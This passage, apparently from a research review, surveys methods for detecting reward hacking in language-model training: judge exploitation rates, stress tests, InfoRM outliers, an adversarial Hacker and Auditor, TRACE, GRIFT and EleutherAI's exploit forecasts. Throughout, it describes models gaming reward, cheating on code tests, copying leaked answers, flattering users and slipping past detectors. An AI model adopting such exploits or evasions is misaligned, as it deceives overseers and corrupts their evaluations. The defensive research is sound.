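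At regular checkpoints, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers against the same criteria. Because everything except the judge was identical, any gap between the two rewards came from differences in judgment. The researchers call the training judge's mistakes verifier failure, and measured them with an exploitation rate:

E = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

The sum covers every criterion for 300 test questions, and w is the criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not 25 steps earlier, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel judges reject it. The rate is the share of newly given credit that all three panel judges reject.

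| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | 39% rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63% rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score, peak and final | 0.293, 0.277 | 0.319, 0.316 |

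With the weaker judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's reward levelled off. The model's score on HealthBench, a held-out set of medical questions with criteria written by physicians, followed a similar pattern, peaking at step 200 and losing a quarter of its gain by step 450. Repeating the medical experiment with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters gave nearly the same rise in the exploitation rate, so the problem wasn't confined to small models.

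Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 undeserved credits by cause. In 36 percent, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some of them. In another 35 percent, the judge gave credit for something the answer never stated. In the remaining 29 percent, the answer covered a related topic but not the specific point. Training produced more mistakes of the same kinds, in nearly the same proportions. The proportions were also similar for the two judges, although the weaker one made about seven times as many errors.

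### Is the panel right?

The researchers treat the exploitation rate as a conservative estimate because all three panel judges must reject a credit before it counts as exploitation. They also checked the judges against medical and scientific experts, using answers from older models. They measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "pass" and "fail" labels. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, and the panel judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3.

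GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel judges and the panel's unanimous rejections, which scored 80.5 and 80.3. There is therefore little reason to assume that the panel is right when it rejects a credit from GPT-OSS-120B. Some of the 15 to 28 percent in those runs may be the panel's errors.

Random errors by the judge can also raise the exploitation rate. Suppose the answers fail to meet 700 criteria, and at each checkpoint the judge wrongly credits a random 5 percent of them, or 35. About 33 of these wrong credits will be new each time. If the policy has also learned to meet 100 more criteria, the rate is 33 out of 133, or 25 percent. If learning slows to 20 new criteria, the rate rises to 62 percent, even though the policy isn't exploiting the judge.

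Random errors of this kind wouldn't make the training reward keep rising further above the panel's reward, as it did with GPT-4o-mini. That widening gap and the decline on HealthBench are better evidence of reward hacking than the exploitation rate alone. But each configuration had only one training run, so we don't know how much these curves would vary with another random seed.

Using the panel is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a cheaper signal that needs no judge. They put the criteria in the prompt and let the policy write ten answers to each question. Then they calculated how probable the policy found those answers with and without the criteria:

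Δ = average log-probability without the criteria − average log-probability with them

Both averages are per token. A Δ near zero means the policy already writes much as it would if it could see the criteria. Within each run, Δ closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. In the runs with the weaker judge, Δ stopped improving midway through training, while the training reward kept rising until the end or nearly the end. Developers could use Δ to decide when to stop training, but it can't show which criteria the policy is exploiting.

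### When the criteria are the problem

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer if the criteria leave something out. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from before and after training, once with the criteria and once without. In the medical run trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions with the criteria, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent without them.

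The panel's ratings on a 7-point scale suggest why. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The panel preferred the original models in all four runs. Overall quality still fell with a better training judge, but by less. In medicine it fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini and 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B, and in science by 1.65 and 0.31 points respectively.

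The researchers think this happens because a rubric can easily list what an answer should contain, but not every way it could go wrong. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, those that rewarded an answer for including something carried 90.2 percent of the weight. Training raised the share of these criteria that answers met from 27.6 to 42.5 percent. Criteria that forbade something or checked whether claims were true carried 8.6 percent of the weight, and the share met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

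Treating the two kinds of criteria as reward components gives weighted changes of about +13.4 and −0.2 percentage points, so the first kind accounts for slightly more than the whole gain. In this case, a simple component record that separated the two kinds would have pointed to the problem. But the gain would be just as lopsided if the answers had become more complete and stayed accurate, so the team would still need the comparison without the criteria.

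That comparison has its own bias. The judges were instructed to pay special attention to factual errors and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several mistakes, and conciseness was one of the five qualities they rated. A user who wants a thorough answer might be less critical of the trained model.

HealthBench scores for the same medical run were more favourable, rising until step 350 and then staying nearly level. But 76.1 percent of the weight in HealthBench's criteria also rewards what an answer includes. A held-out measure built like the reward can miss the reward's flaws, as OpenAI's user trials of GPT-4o did. The log-probability signal has a similar weakness because it treats the criteria as the goal. It kept improving in both runs with the stronger judge, even though the panel preferred the original models when judging without the criteria.

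### Altering an answer and scoring it again

A second judge may share the first one's biases. A more direct check is to change only the suspicious feature and have the original judge score the output again. The Evaluator Stress Test (Akter et al.) does this systematically.

For an answer y with score J(y), the test works as follows:

1. Write five versions with a different format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings. The length must stay within 5 percent of the original.
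2. Write five versions that paraphrase the answer or extract its key information, keeping the format.
3. Discard versions that seem to have changed the meaning. One program measures their similarity to the original, and another checks whether each text implies the other.
4. Score the remaining versions and average the drop in score for each kind of change.

The averages are the format sensitivity, Δfmt, and the content sensitivity, Δcnt. The test combines them as

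G = Δfmt / (Δfmt + Δcnt + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Values above 0.6 count as evidence of gaming. Suppose the judge gives one of the coding assistant's answers 0.90, the reformatted versions average 0.60 and the paraphrased ones average 0.80. The drops are 0.30 and 0.10, so G is 0.75 and the test flags the answer.

Akter and colleagues tried this on four tasks: summarising, following instructions, refusing unsafe requests, and answering questions with citations. For each task, they trained two sizes of Llama 3 in two ways, each with two judges, which gave 32 combinations in total. Three people labelled 300 pairs of answers per task. The full system combined the stress test with one detector that tracks the correlation between judge and human scores and another that looks for correct answers with invalid reasoning.

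The abstract reports a precision of 74.2 percent and a recall of 78.6 percent, which match the paper's figures for its best task, summaries judged by GPT-4. Two other tables give a precision of 71.7 percent and a recall of 75.2 percent across the whole set, for an F1 of 0.73. Removing the stress test lowered F1 to 0.69, more than removing either of the other detectors did. Combining the full system with a judge whose prompt warned about gaming raised F1 to 0.79.

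The system also performed reasonably well under new conditions. F1 fell only to 0.71 when the researchers tested kinds of rewording they had not used to set the threshold. When they trained models to evade the test using a description of how it works, precision fell to 65.9 percent and recall to 68.7 percent.

### Where the stress test fails

The formula divides one sensitivity by the sum of both, so the result depends only on their relative size. If reformatting lowers a score by 0.02 and paraphrasing lowers it by 0.01, G is 0.67 and the test flags the answer, even though its format barely affected the score. This could happen often with a good judge, because the paraphrases must keep the original meaning and should therefore get nearly the same score.

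The paper says that G lies between 0 and 1, but this holds only if neither sensitivity is negative. In its example of gaming, the sensitivities are +0.31 and −0.12, which gives a G of 1.63. The test still flags that answer. But if the sensitivities were +0.10 and −0.11, G would be about −10, and the test would miss an answer whose score depended on its format. Reading the two sensitivities separately avoids both problems.

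The test also misses exploits that survive a change of format. The researchers collected 150 examples of each of three such exploits and measured the percentage that each method caught:

| Exploit | Stress test | Judge–human correlation | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on format | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident false statements | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Agreeing with the user | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
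| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

Reformatting an answer that contains false statements doesn't correct them, so the judge's score doesn't change much. The correlation detector did better because people marked these answers down when the judge did not. With GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation between judge and human scores fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth. But each new correlation requires new human scores. The paper's protocol calls for human labels only at the start and for occasional checks, so a team that follows it may have too few to detect the decline.

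Altering an answer can also accidentally change its meaning. Format changes that failed the automatic checks produced false alarms 18.3 percent of the time, compared with 6.2 percent for those that passed. In another 23 cases, the checks missed a change in meaning that human readers saw, and the test's scores for those cases were unreliable.

### Comparing scores by feature

When a team already suspects a feature, it can compare the scores of saved answers with and without it, as OpenAI did to trace its models' frequent mentions of goblins. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* cites a 175 percent increase in mentions of "goblin" after the launch of GPT-5.1, but a word count could not show which reward was responsible.

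Some tasks tend to produce both fantasy creatures and high scores, so it matters to compare answers to the same task. Even then, answers with goblins may differ in other ways. They may be more playful, for example, and playful answers may score higher in general. OpenAI's finding that answers with creature words tended to score higher is consistent with either the words themselves or the playfulness raising the score.

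Replacing only the creature in each answer and scoring it again would separate the two explanations. If "a goblin in the code" scored much higher than "a fault in the code", the word itself would be raising the reward. If the scores hardly changed, the higher reward probably came from something that tends to appear with the word.

### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

If no better score exists, a team can examine behaviour instead. In 2022, Pan and colleagues proposed a task called Polynomaly for doing this. They noted that in areas such as traffic control or epidemic policy, the true reward may be visible only occasionally or never. Their detector therefore receives a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable though not the best possible, and must classify each policy in a separate collection as acceptable or problematic.

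To create the reference labels, the researchers estimated each policy's true reward from 5 to 32 rollouts. One researcher then compared each policy with the others and labelled it acceptable, problematic or ambiguous. They used small and medium-sized models as the trusted policies because these had earned a reasonable true reward without hacking in the earlier experiments. The larger models sometimes switched abruptly to a different behaviour.

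In principle, a detector could place the suspect policy and a trusted one in the same situations and measure how differently they act. A merging car that stops on the ramp would stand out from a trusted policy that merges. But so would a car that had found a safer way to merge, because a policy can't improve on the trusted one without acting differently. The comparison is therefore more useful for choosing which behavior to inspect than for deciding whether that behavior is bad. For the coding assistant, the trusted policy could be an early checkpoint that programmers had reviewed. A reviewer could read the prompts on which the later answers differ most from the early ones.

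### Why did the judge's rating rise?

The coding assistant's developers have four explanations to test: clearer code, confident comments that sway the judge, a replacement judge, and tests too hard to register real progress. They could start by having the original judge score saved answers from the baseline and from the later checkpoint, with and without comments. A judge from another family could then do the same. Here is one possible outcome:

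| Judge and version of the answers | Baseline | Later | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge, answers as written | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Original judge, comments removed | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Second judge, answers as written | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| Second judge, comments removed | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.06 |

The original judge still gives the later answers much higher scores than the early ones, so a change of judge didn't cause the rise. If it had, the original judge would have scored both sets at about 0.50, and the new judge would have scored both at about 0.90.

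Removing comments cuts the rise from 0.40 to 0.07, so comments account for most of it. If the assistant had mainly learned to write clearer code, most of the rise would have remained. But comments can be useful, so the developers should also replace accurate comments with equally confident false ones. If the rating stays near 0.90, the judge is rewarding the comments' tone rather than their information. If it drops sharply, the rating depends at least partly on whether the comments are true, and the original ones may have deserved their score.

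The developers could check whether the tests are too hard by writing new hidden tests at several levels of difficulty. A clear gain on the easier ones would mean that the assistant had improved in a way the reward's tests could not detect. That gain wouldn't rule out an exploit of the judge, because the assistant can improve and exploit the judge in the same run.

The second judge alone would have misled the developers, because its scores rose by 0.32 and re-scoring the code without comments undermines this apparent evidence of improvement. Mahmoud and colleagues do not rule out that their panel and training judges also share some mistakes. If three judges each miss a certain kind of error 10 percent of the time, all three will miss it about once in a thousand cases if their mistakes are independent, but could miss it as often as once in ten if they share the same cause.

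Removing comments exposed the shared bias here only because someone already suspected comments. If all the judges also overlooked a subtle security flaw in neatly organised code, neither adding judges nor deleting comments would reveal it. A test that attacked the program might reveal it, and so might a programmer who reviewed the code without seeing the judges' scores.

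## What do methods that examine the models themselves add?

Hidden tests and second judges examine what a policy produces. Other detectors use the intermediate values that a policy or reward model computes, or test how the policy reached its answer. These detectors could be most useful when the reward record shows no sign of a problem, as in the coding assistant's test-led run, where most of the gain came from the tests.

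### Outliers inside a reward model

A reward model converts an answer into a long list of numbers, called the answer's internal representation, and then reduces that list to a score. Two answers with the same score can have very different representations. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses these representations to look for answers unlike those the policy wrote before reinforcement learning.

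Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into 128 or 256 numbers and predicts the score from these alone. Its training maximises

I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

X stands for the answers, Y for which answer people preferred, and S for the compressed representation. I is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. The first term favours representations that predict people's preferences. The second penalises any other detail about the answers, such as length, and β sets the balance between the two.

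Miao and colleagues then collect answers from the policy as it was before reinforcement learning, when it had only learned from example conversations. The representations of these answers form a reference cloud with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely each coordinate spreads and how the coordinates vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new answer s from this cloud is

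d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

With a single coordinate, this is (s − μ)²/σ², the square of the ordinary z-score. With several coordinates, it also takes their correlations into account. Suppose the representation has two coordinates, x and y, and that in the reference cloud each has a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with the other. The formula becomes

d² = (x² − 1.6xy + y²) / 0.36

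| Answer | x | y | d² | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4.4 | 0.11 |
| B | 2 | −2 | 40 | 0.000000002 |

Both answers lie two standard deviations from the mean on each coordinate, so a threshold of 3 on each coordinate would flag neither. They are also the same straight-line distance from the centre. But x and y usually rise and fall together, and only B breaks that pattern.

If the reference cloud has a multivariate normal distribution, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per coordinate. The last column shows the resulting probability that a reference answer would lie at least as far out. For two coordinates, this is e^(−d²/2). An answer with a probability below 0.01 counts as an outlier. The monitoring statistic, called the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, is the share of the policy's answers that are outliers.

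Miao and colleagues tested it on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and on 15 sets of prompts. GPT-4 labelled an answer as hacked if it was badly repetitive, needlessly cautious or off-topic. In the paper's plots, hacked answers lie far from the reference cloud and most other answers lie close to it. When the policy trained on an ordinary reward model and InfoRM served only as the monitor, the share of outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. For one of the four models, the researchers used this share to decide when to stop training. GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers to those from a full run and to those from a run with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

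The bottleneck appears to be essential, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation did not reliably match the hacked answers. However, GPT-4's labels cover faults that any reader could see, so the results are little evidence about well-hidden exploits. One comparison is also partly circular. The researchers trained some policies with a penalty on the Mahalanobis distance, then cited those policies' low share of outliers as evidence that the penalty had reduced hacking, but the penalty would have lowered that share even if hacking had not decreased.

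### The reference cloud is a baseline

The distance depends on its baseline as much as a z-score does. If x and y had the same spread in the reference cloud but no correlation, answers A and B would both have d² = 8 and a probability of 0.018, and neither would be an outlier. Like a z-score, the test can also flag learning that involves no reward hacking, because better answers may fall outside the cloud.

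The probabilities are also less exact than they look. To bring the reference cloud closer to a normal distribution, the researchers remove the answers furthest from its centre, which also shrinks the cloud. In the two-coordinate example, estimating the covariance from only the innermost 95 percent of reference answers would make the test flag about 2 percent of ordinary answers instead of 1 percent. A team could check the actual rate by running the test on fresh answers from the original model.

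Adding coordinates can hide an unusual value in one of them. With 128 uncorrelated coordinates, an ordinary answer has a d² of about 128, and the threshold for a probability of 0.01 is about 168. An answer that is five standard deviations out on one coordinate and ordinary on the rest would have a d² of about 152, so the test would not flag it. The researchers transform the representations before the test to make hacked answers stand out, which may reduce this problem.

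The original InfoRM paper, from 2024, used a different statistic, the Cluster Separation Index. It sorts the trained policy's answers into clusters and finds the straight-line distance dᵢ from the centre of each cluster to the nearest answer from the original model. It then adds up the distances, weighted by the number of answers in each cluster, |Cᵢ|:

CSI = Σ |Cᵢ| dᵢ

A cluster of ten answers at a distance of 3 adds 30 to the older index, and twenty answers at that distance add 60. The index has no natural threshold because it depends on how many answers the team samples and on the scale of the representation. It also ignores correlations. The outlier share always lies between 0 and 1, and its threshold has a stated meaning. But the older index doesn't assume a normal distribution. If the original model's answers form several separate groups, such as refusals and ordinary replies, a single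 mean and covariance describe them poorly, and the distance to the nearest answer may work better.

### An auditor trained on a second model's exploits

InfoRM's test flags any sufficiently unusual answer. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, instead train a detector, the Auditor, on examples of exploits found by a second model, the Hacker. The Hacker starts as a copy of the model before reinforcement learning and is trained to get high scores from a fixed reward model while avoiding detection. The Auditor is a small neural network that uses the reward model's representation of an answer to estimate the probability that the answer is genuine.

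The Hacker can also earn a high score by writing a good answer, so the researchers need a way to pick out its exploits. For each prompt, they have one answer that people preferred and one that people rejected. They calculate

S = (1 − C) × G

G is the amount by which the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred one, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. It is zero if the Hacker's answer scores no higher than the preferred one. C compares two directions in the reward model's representation, one from the rejected answer to the preferred answer and the other from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. It is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. If the rejected answer scores 0.5, the preferred answer 0.7 and the Hacker's 0.9, G is 1. If C is then 0.9, S is only 0.1, because the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in much the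 same way as the preferred answer. If C is 0.2, S is 0.8, and the Hacker's answer is a likely exploit.

The two models train against each other, so the Auditor keeps seeing new exploits. The researchers then freeze the Auditor and use its estimate A to reduce the reward in an ordinary training run:

R_gated = R × A^γ

With γ = 2, an answer that scores 0.90 keeps a reward of 0.71 if A is 0.89, but only 0.04 if A is 0.21. These values of A are the Auditor's averages in a test with 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all of which the reward model had scored above 0.85:

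| Source of the score | Average for genuine answers | Average for exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The reward model's scores are close because the researchers selected only high-scoring answers. The comparison between the Auditor and GPT-4 is more informative. It suggests that the reward model's representation contains evidence of exploits that GPT-4 did not detect in the text.

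The paper also reports the AUC, which is the probability that a detector ranks a random exploit as more suspicious than a random genuine answer. Guessing gives 0.5. The Auditor scored 0.82 for sycophancy, 0.79 for excessive length and 0.84 for cheating on code tests. An Auditor trained on sycophancy also worked fairly well on length, and vice versa, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Auditors transferred poorly to or from code cheating, with AUCs of 0.55 to 0.62.

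The paper also reports false-positive and false-negative rates between 4.4 and 8.6 percent for the three tasks, which are hard to reconcile with these results. For sycophancy, error rates that low would require an AUC of at least 0.85, so the two sets of figures can't both come from running the same Auditor on the same answers. The test sets may have been different.

The effect on training is easier to interpret. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on programming tasks, where GPT-4 decided which answers cheated:

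| Training method | Answers that cheated on tests | Held-out problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| With a reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| With the Auditor | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The fourth row shows results with the Hacker's answers but without the Auditor. Most of the reduction in cheating came from those answers, and the Auditor reduced cheating further.

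The genuine answers came from an existing dataset while the Hacker wrote the exploits, so the Auditor may have partly learned to recognise who wrote an answer. The better training results suggest, however, that it learned more than that. The Auditor also can't be expected to detect an exploit that moves an answer in the same direction as people's preferences, or one that arises because the preferences were mistaken. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and note that the method needs a fixed reward model whose internal values are accessible.

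When the Hacker was trained only to cheat on code tests, its rate of sycophantic answers rose from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, although nothing rewarded sycophancy. A team that finds one exploit therefore has a reason to look for others in unrelated tasks.

### How early can the policy earn the reward?

InfoRM and the Auditor need a reward model with internal values, so they cannot be used with unit tests and the other automatic checks that many programming and mathematics systems rely on. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that examine the policy instead. Both address cases where the policy takes a shortcut but writes reasoning that looks sound. For example, the prompt may accidentally contain the correct answer, and the policy may copy it after several lines of plausible algebra.

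TRACE, from the earlier paper *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, is the simpler method. It cuts off the policy's written reasoning at several points, makes the policy answer immediately each time, and checks whether the answer earns the reward. If a shortcut is easier than the task, the policy should be able to earn the reward with little reasoning.

Here is an invented example with average rewards over many attempts:

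| Share of the reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Copies a leaked answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

Both policies earn full marks in the end, so their reward records would be identical. The area under the curve of reward against reasoning is 0.35 for the first policy and 0.90 for the second.

A high area under the curve doesn't prove that a policy is cheating, because the policy may be able to answer an easy question correctly with little reasoning. Comparing the curve with the original model's on the same questions would help, but training can also reduce the reasoning a policy needs without cheating. The method would miss an exploit that takes as much reasoning as solving the task, such as studying a complicated test program to find a flaw. Each answer it examines also requires generating several extra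 answers and checking the reward for each.

### Fingerprints from the policy's gradients

The other method, GRIFT, is Wang, Pham and colleagues' own. It uses gradients, which show how the policy's parameters would have to change to make a piece of text more likely. The idea is that copying an answer and working one out involve different calculations, and so produce different gradients even when the text looks similar. The method has four steps:

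1. Choose the five layers of the model in which the internal representation changes most.
2. Add a small set of adjustable parameters to these layers and calculate the gradient of the written reasoning with respect to them.
3. Compress the gradient with a random projection and scale it to length 1. The result is the answer's fingerprint.
4. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters, read the 16 answers closest to the centre of each, and decide which cluster contains the hacking.

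Each answer then gets a score based on its squared distances from the centre of the hacking cluster, d_h, and the centre of the genuine cluster, d_g:

score = e^(−d_h) / (e^(−d_h) + e^(−d_g))

If d_h is 0.4 and d_g is 1.2, the score is 0.69, so the answer probably belongs with the hacked ones.

For the mathematics and programming tests, the researchers put a hint in the prompt that revealed the solution. In mathematics, the hint was a problem number that was actually the answer. They labelled a response as hacked if it was correct with the right hint but wrong with a false one. The third test used multiple-choice logic questions, which a policy can answer correctly by guessing, so GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning supported the answer.

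GRIFT reached an F1 score of about 0.80 on the logic questions, compared with about 0.60 for TRACE and 0.40 for a language model that read the reasoning. On programming, GRIFT scored about 0.80, TRACE about 0.60 and the language model about 0.10. In the early steps of the mathematics run, GRIFT already detected hacking reliably, while TRACE reached at most 0.53 and the language model 0.43.

The comparison somewhat favours GRIFT, because it had labels for 32 answers and the other two methods had none. Strong language models, not a human expert, supplied these labels. F1 also depends on how common hacking is. A detector that flagged every answer would score 0.67 if half of them were hacked and 0.82 if 70 percent were, so an F1 of 0.80 is not impressive when hacking is that common.

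Another problem is that GRIFT's clustering algorithm tends to form groups of similar size. This made its accuracy fall once more than 90 percent of answers were hacked, and it could also cause errors when hacking is rare. If only one answer in a thousand used an exploit, the two clusters might separate long answers from short ones, or algebra from geometry, and the 32 answers might include no exploits. The tests focused on the period when hacking was present but not yet dominant, so they don't show whether this happens.

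Wang, Pham and colleagues also used the scores to repair a policy. They stopped the mathematics run partway, sampled correct answers, removed those that looked hacked, and trained the policy to imitate the rest. At that point, the policy solved 30.5 percent of test problems without relying on the hint. Imitating correct answers raised this to 32.0 percent when they were chosen randomly, 35.0 percent when chosen with TRACE, and 37.1 percent when chosen with GRIFT. Continuing the original training reduced it to 5.7 percent. A policy trained without any hints reached 48.4 percent, so the filtering recovered only part of the loss.

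### Forecasting exploits before they spread

All these methods look for exploits that are already in the sampled answers. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to forecast, while exploits were still rare, which ones a model would adopt. The planted-word experiments showed that an exploit's starting frequency affects how soon it takes over, but measuring a frequency of one in a million by ordinary sampling would take millions of answers.

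EleutherAI used importance sampling, which makes a rare event common and then corrects for having done so. The researchers write the opening words of the model's reasoning in a way that leads towards an exploit, let the model continue, and count how often it uses the exploit. They then multiply each success by the ratio between the probability that the model would have written that opening itself, p, and the probability that their own source would have written it, q:

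estimate = (1/m) Σ Eᵢ × p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

Here m is the number of attempts, yᵢ is the opening of attempt i, and Eᵢ is 1 if attempt i uses the exploit and 0 if not. If 40 of 100 attempts use the exploit and every opening is a thousand times less likely under the model than under the source, the estimated rate is 0.4 × 0.001, or 0.04 percent.

The openings need to lead to exploits and still be natural for the model. EleutherAI produced them by training a copy of the model on cheating solutions that contained no reasoning, then having the copy generate reasoning. At the first checkpoint, five-word openings from this copy led to an exploit 4.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for openings written by Claude, which were also much less natural for the model.

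The experiment used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model with 20 billion parameters, and programming problems whose tests had deliberate flaws. The model learned from examples of 14 kinds of exploit, and the researchers tracked how often it used ten other kinds. The table compares their estimates with rates from direct sampling:

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
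| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

The first estimate is about 100,000 times too low, and the last two are impossible as rates. The formula is correct on average over unlimited samples, but a few samples with very large weights can dominate the result. Early in training, the openings also rarely matched how the model actually came to cheat. At checkpoint 15, 62.5 percent of the exploits followed reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". EleutherAI says that these early exploits looked accidental and that exploits began to look deliberate only later in training. A monitor that searches the reasoning for signs of intent would also miss many of the early ones.

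The trend in the early estimates was more useful than the estimates themselves. EleutherAI fitted a line to the early estimates for each kind of exploit and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would later pass 10 percent. The AUC was 0.90 at the earliest cutoff and 1.00 at the second, which included slightly more data. An AUC of 1.00 means that every exploit that later passed 10 percent had a steeper slope than every one that did not. At the second cutoff, the AUC was 0.82 with openings from an unrelated model and 0.52 with openings from Claude.

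However, the test covered only 16 cases, six of which passed 10 percent. Eight of the ten that didn't came from models trained on unrelated material, so the test mostly measured whether the slope could distinguish a model trained to cheat from one that wasn't. Of the 60 pairs that make up the AUC, only 12 compare two kinds of exploit in the same model. EleutherAI gives this as the main reason for caution. It also points out that the model learned from examples instead of by reinforcement learning, and that a real policy may find an exploit that nobody thought to monitor.

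The comparison of forecasting methods also leaves out a plain count of early exploits, which may have been enough to forecast the common ones. The method is more useful for exploits that haven't appeared yet. Four kinds never appeared in direct sampling before checkpoint 25, but the method's estimates for them were already above zero.

### Comparing the methods

The methods differ most in which model a team must have access to and whether it needs to know the exploit beforehand.

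| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Known examples of hacking | Tested during live training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM's outlier share | A reward model with a bottleneck, and answers from the original policy | Training the reward model; each check is then cheap | Not needed | Yes, including as a rule for stopping early |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | The internal values of a fixed reward model | About 72 hours on eight graphics processors in the paper | The Hacker finds them | Yes, by reducing the reward |
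| TRACE | The policy's reasoning, and a way to cut it short | Several extra answers for each one examined | Not needed | On saved checkpoints, in the GRIFT comparison |
| GRIFT | The policy's parameters | One gradient per answer, and reading 32 answers | Labels for those 32 | On saved checkpoints |
| EleutherAI's forecasts | The policy's parameters and output probabilities | Training a copy, then sampling | Needed for each kind of exploit | No, only supervised training |

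The papers don't test all five methods on the same runs, so their figures can't be used to rank the methods. They also use fairly small models, mostly with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

The method that would help the coding assistant's developers depends on the exploit. Suppose that in the test-led run the assistant raised its test score by reading the expected outputs from the test program's memory. The component shares would look normal. TRACE could show that the assistant passes the tests after only a fraction of its reasoning. GRIFT could separate the programs that read the outputs from those that solve the problem, and a programmer reading the 32 examples would probably see the difference. If the developers had anticipated this exploit, EleutherAI's method might have shown that it was becoming more likely before it visibly affected the test score.

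InfoRM and the Auditor could help only if the developers also trained a reward model on people's preferences between programs, because the tests have no representation to examine. Programs that read the outputs might then fall outside InfoRM's reference cloud, and the Auditor might detect them if its Hacker had produced a similar exploit. Both methods are better suited to the judge's rating, where they could detect a group of flattering answers too small to affect the average much.

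The stage of training also matters, because once nearly every answer reads the expected outputs, GRIFT has few honest answers to form a second cluster. TRACE examines each answer separately, so it could still detect the shortcut.
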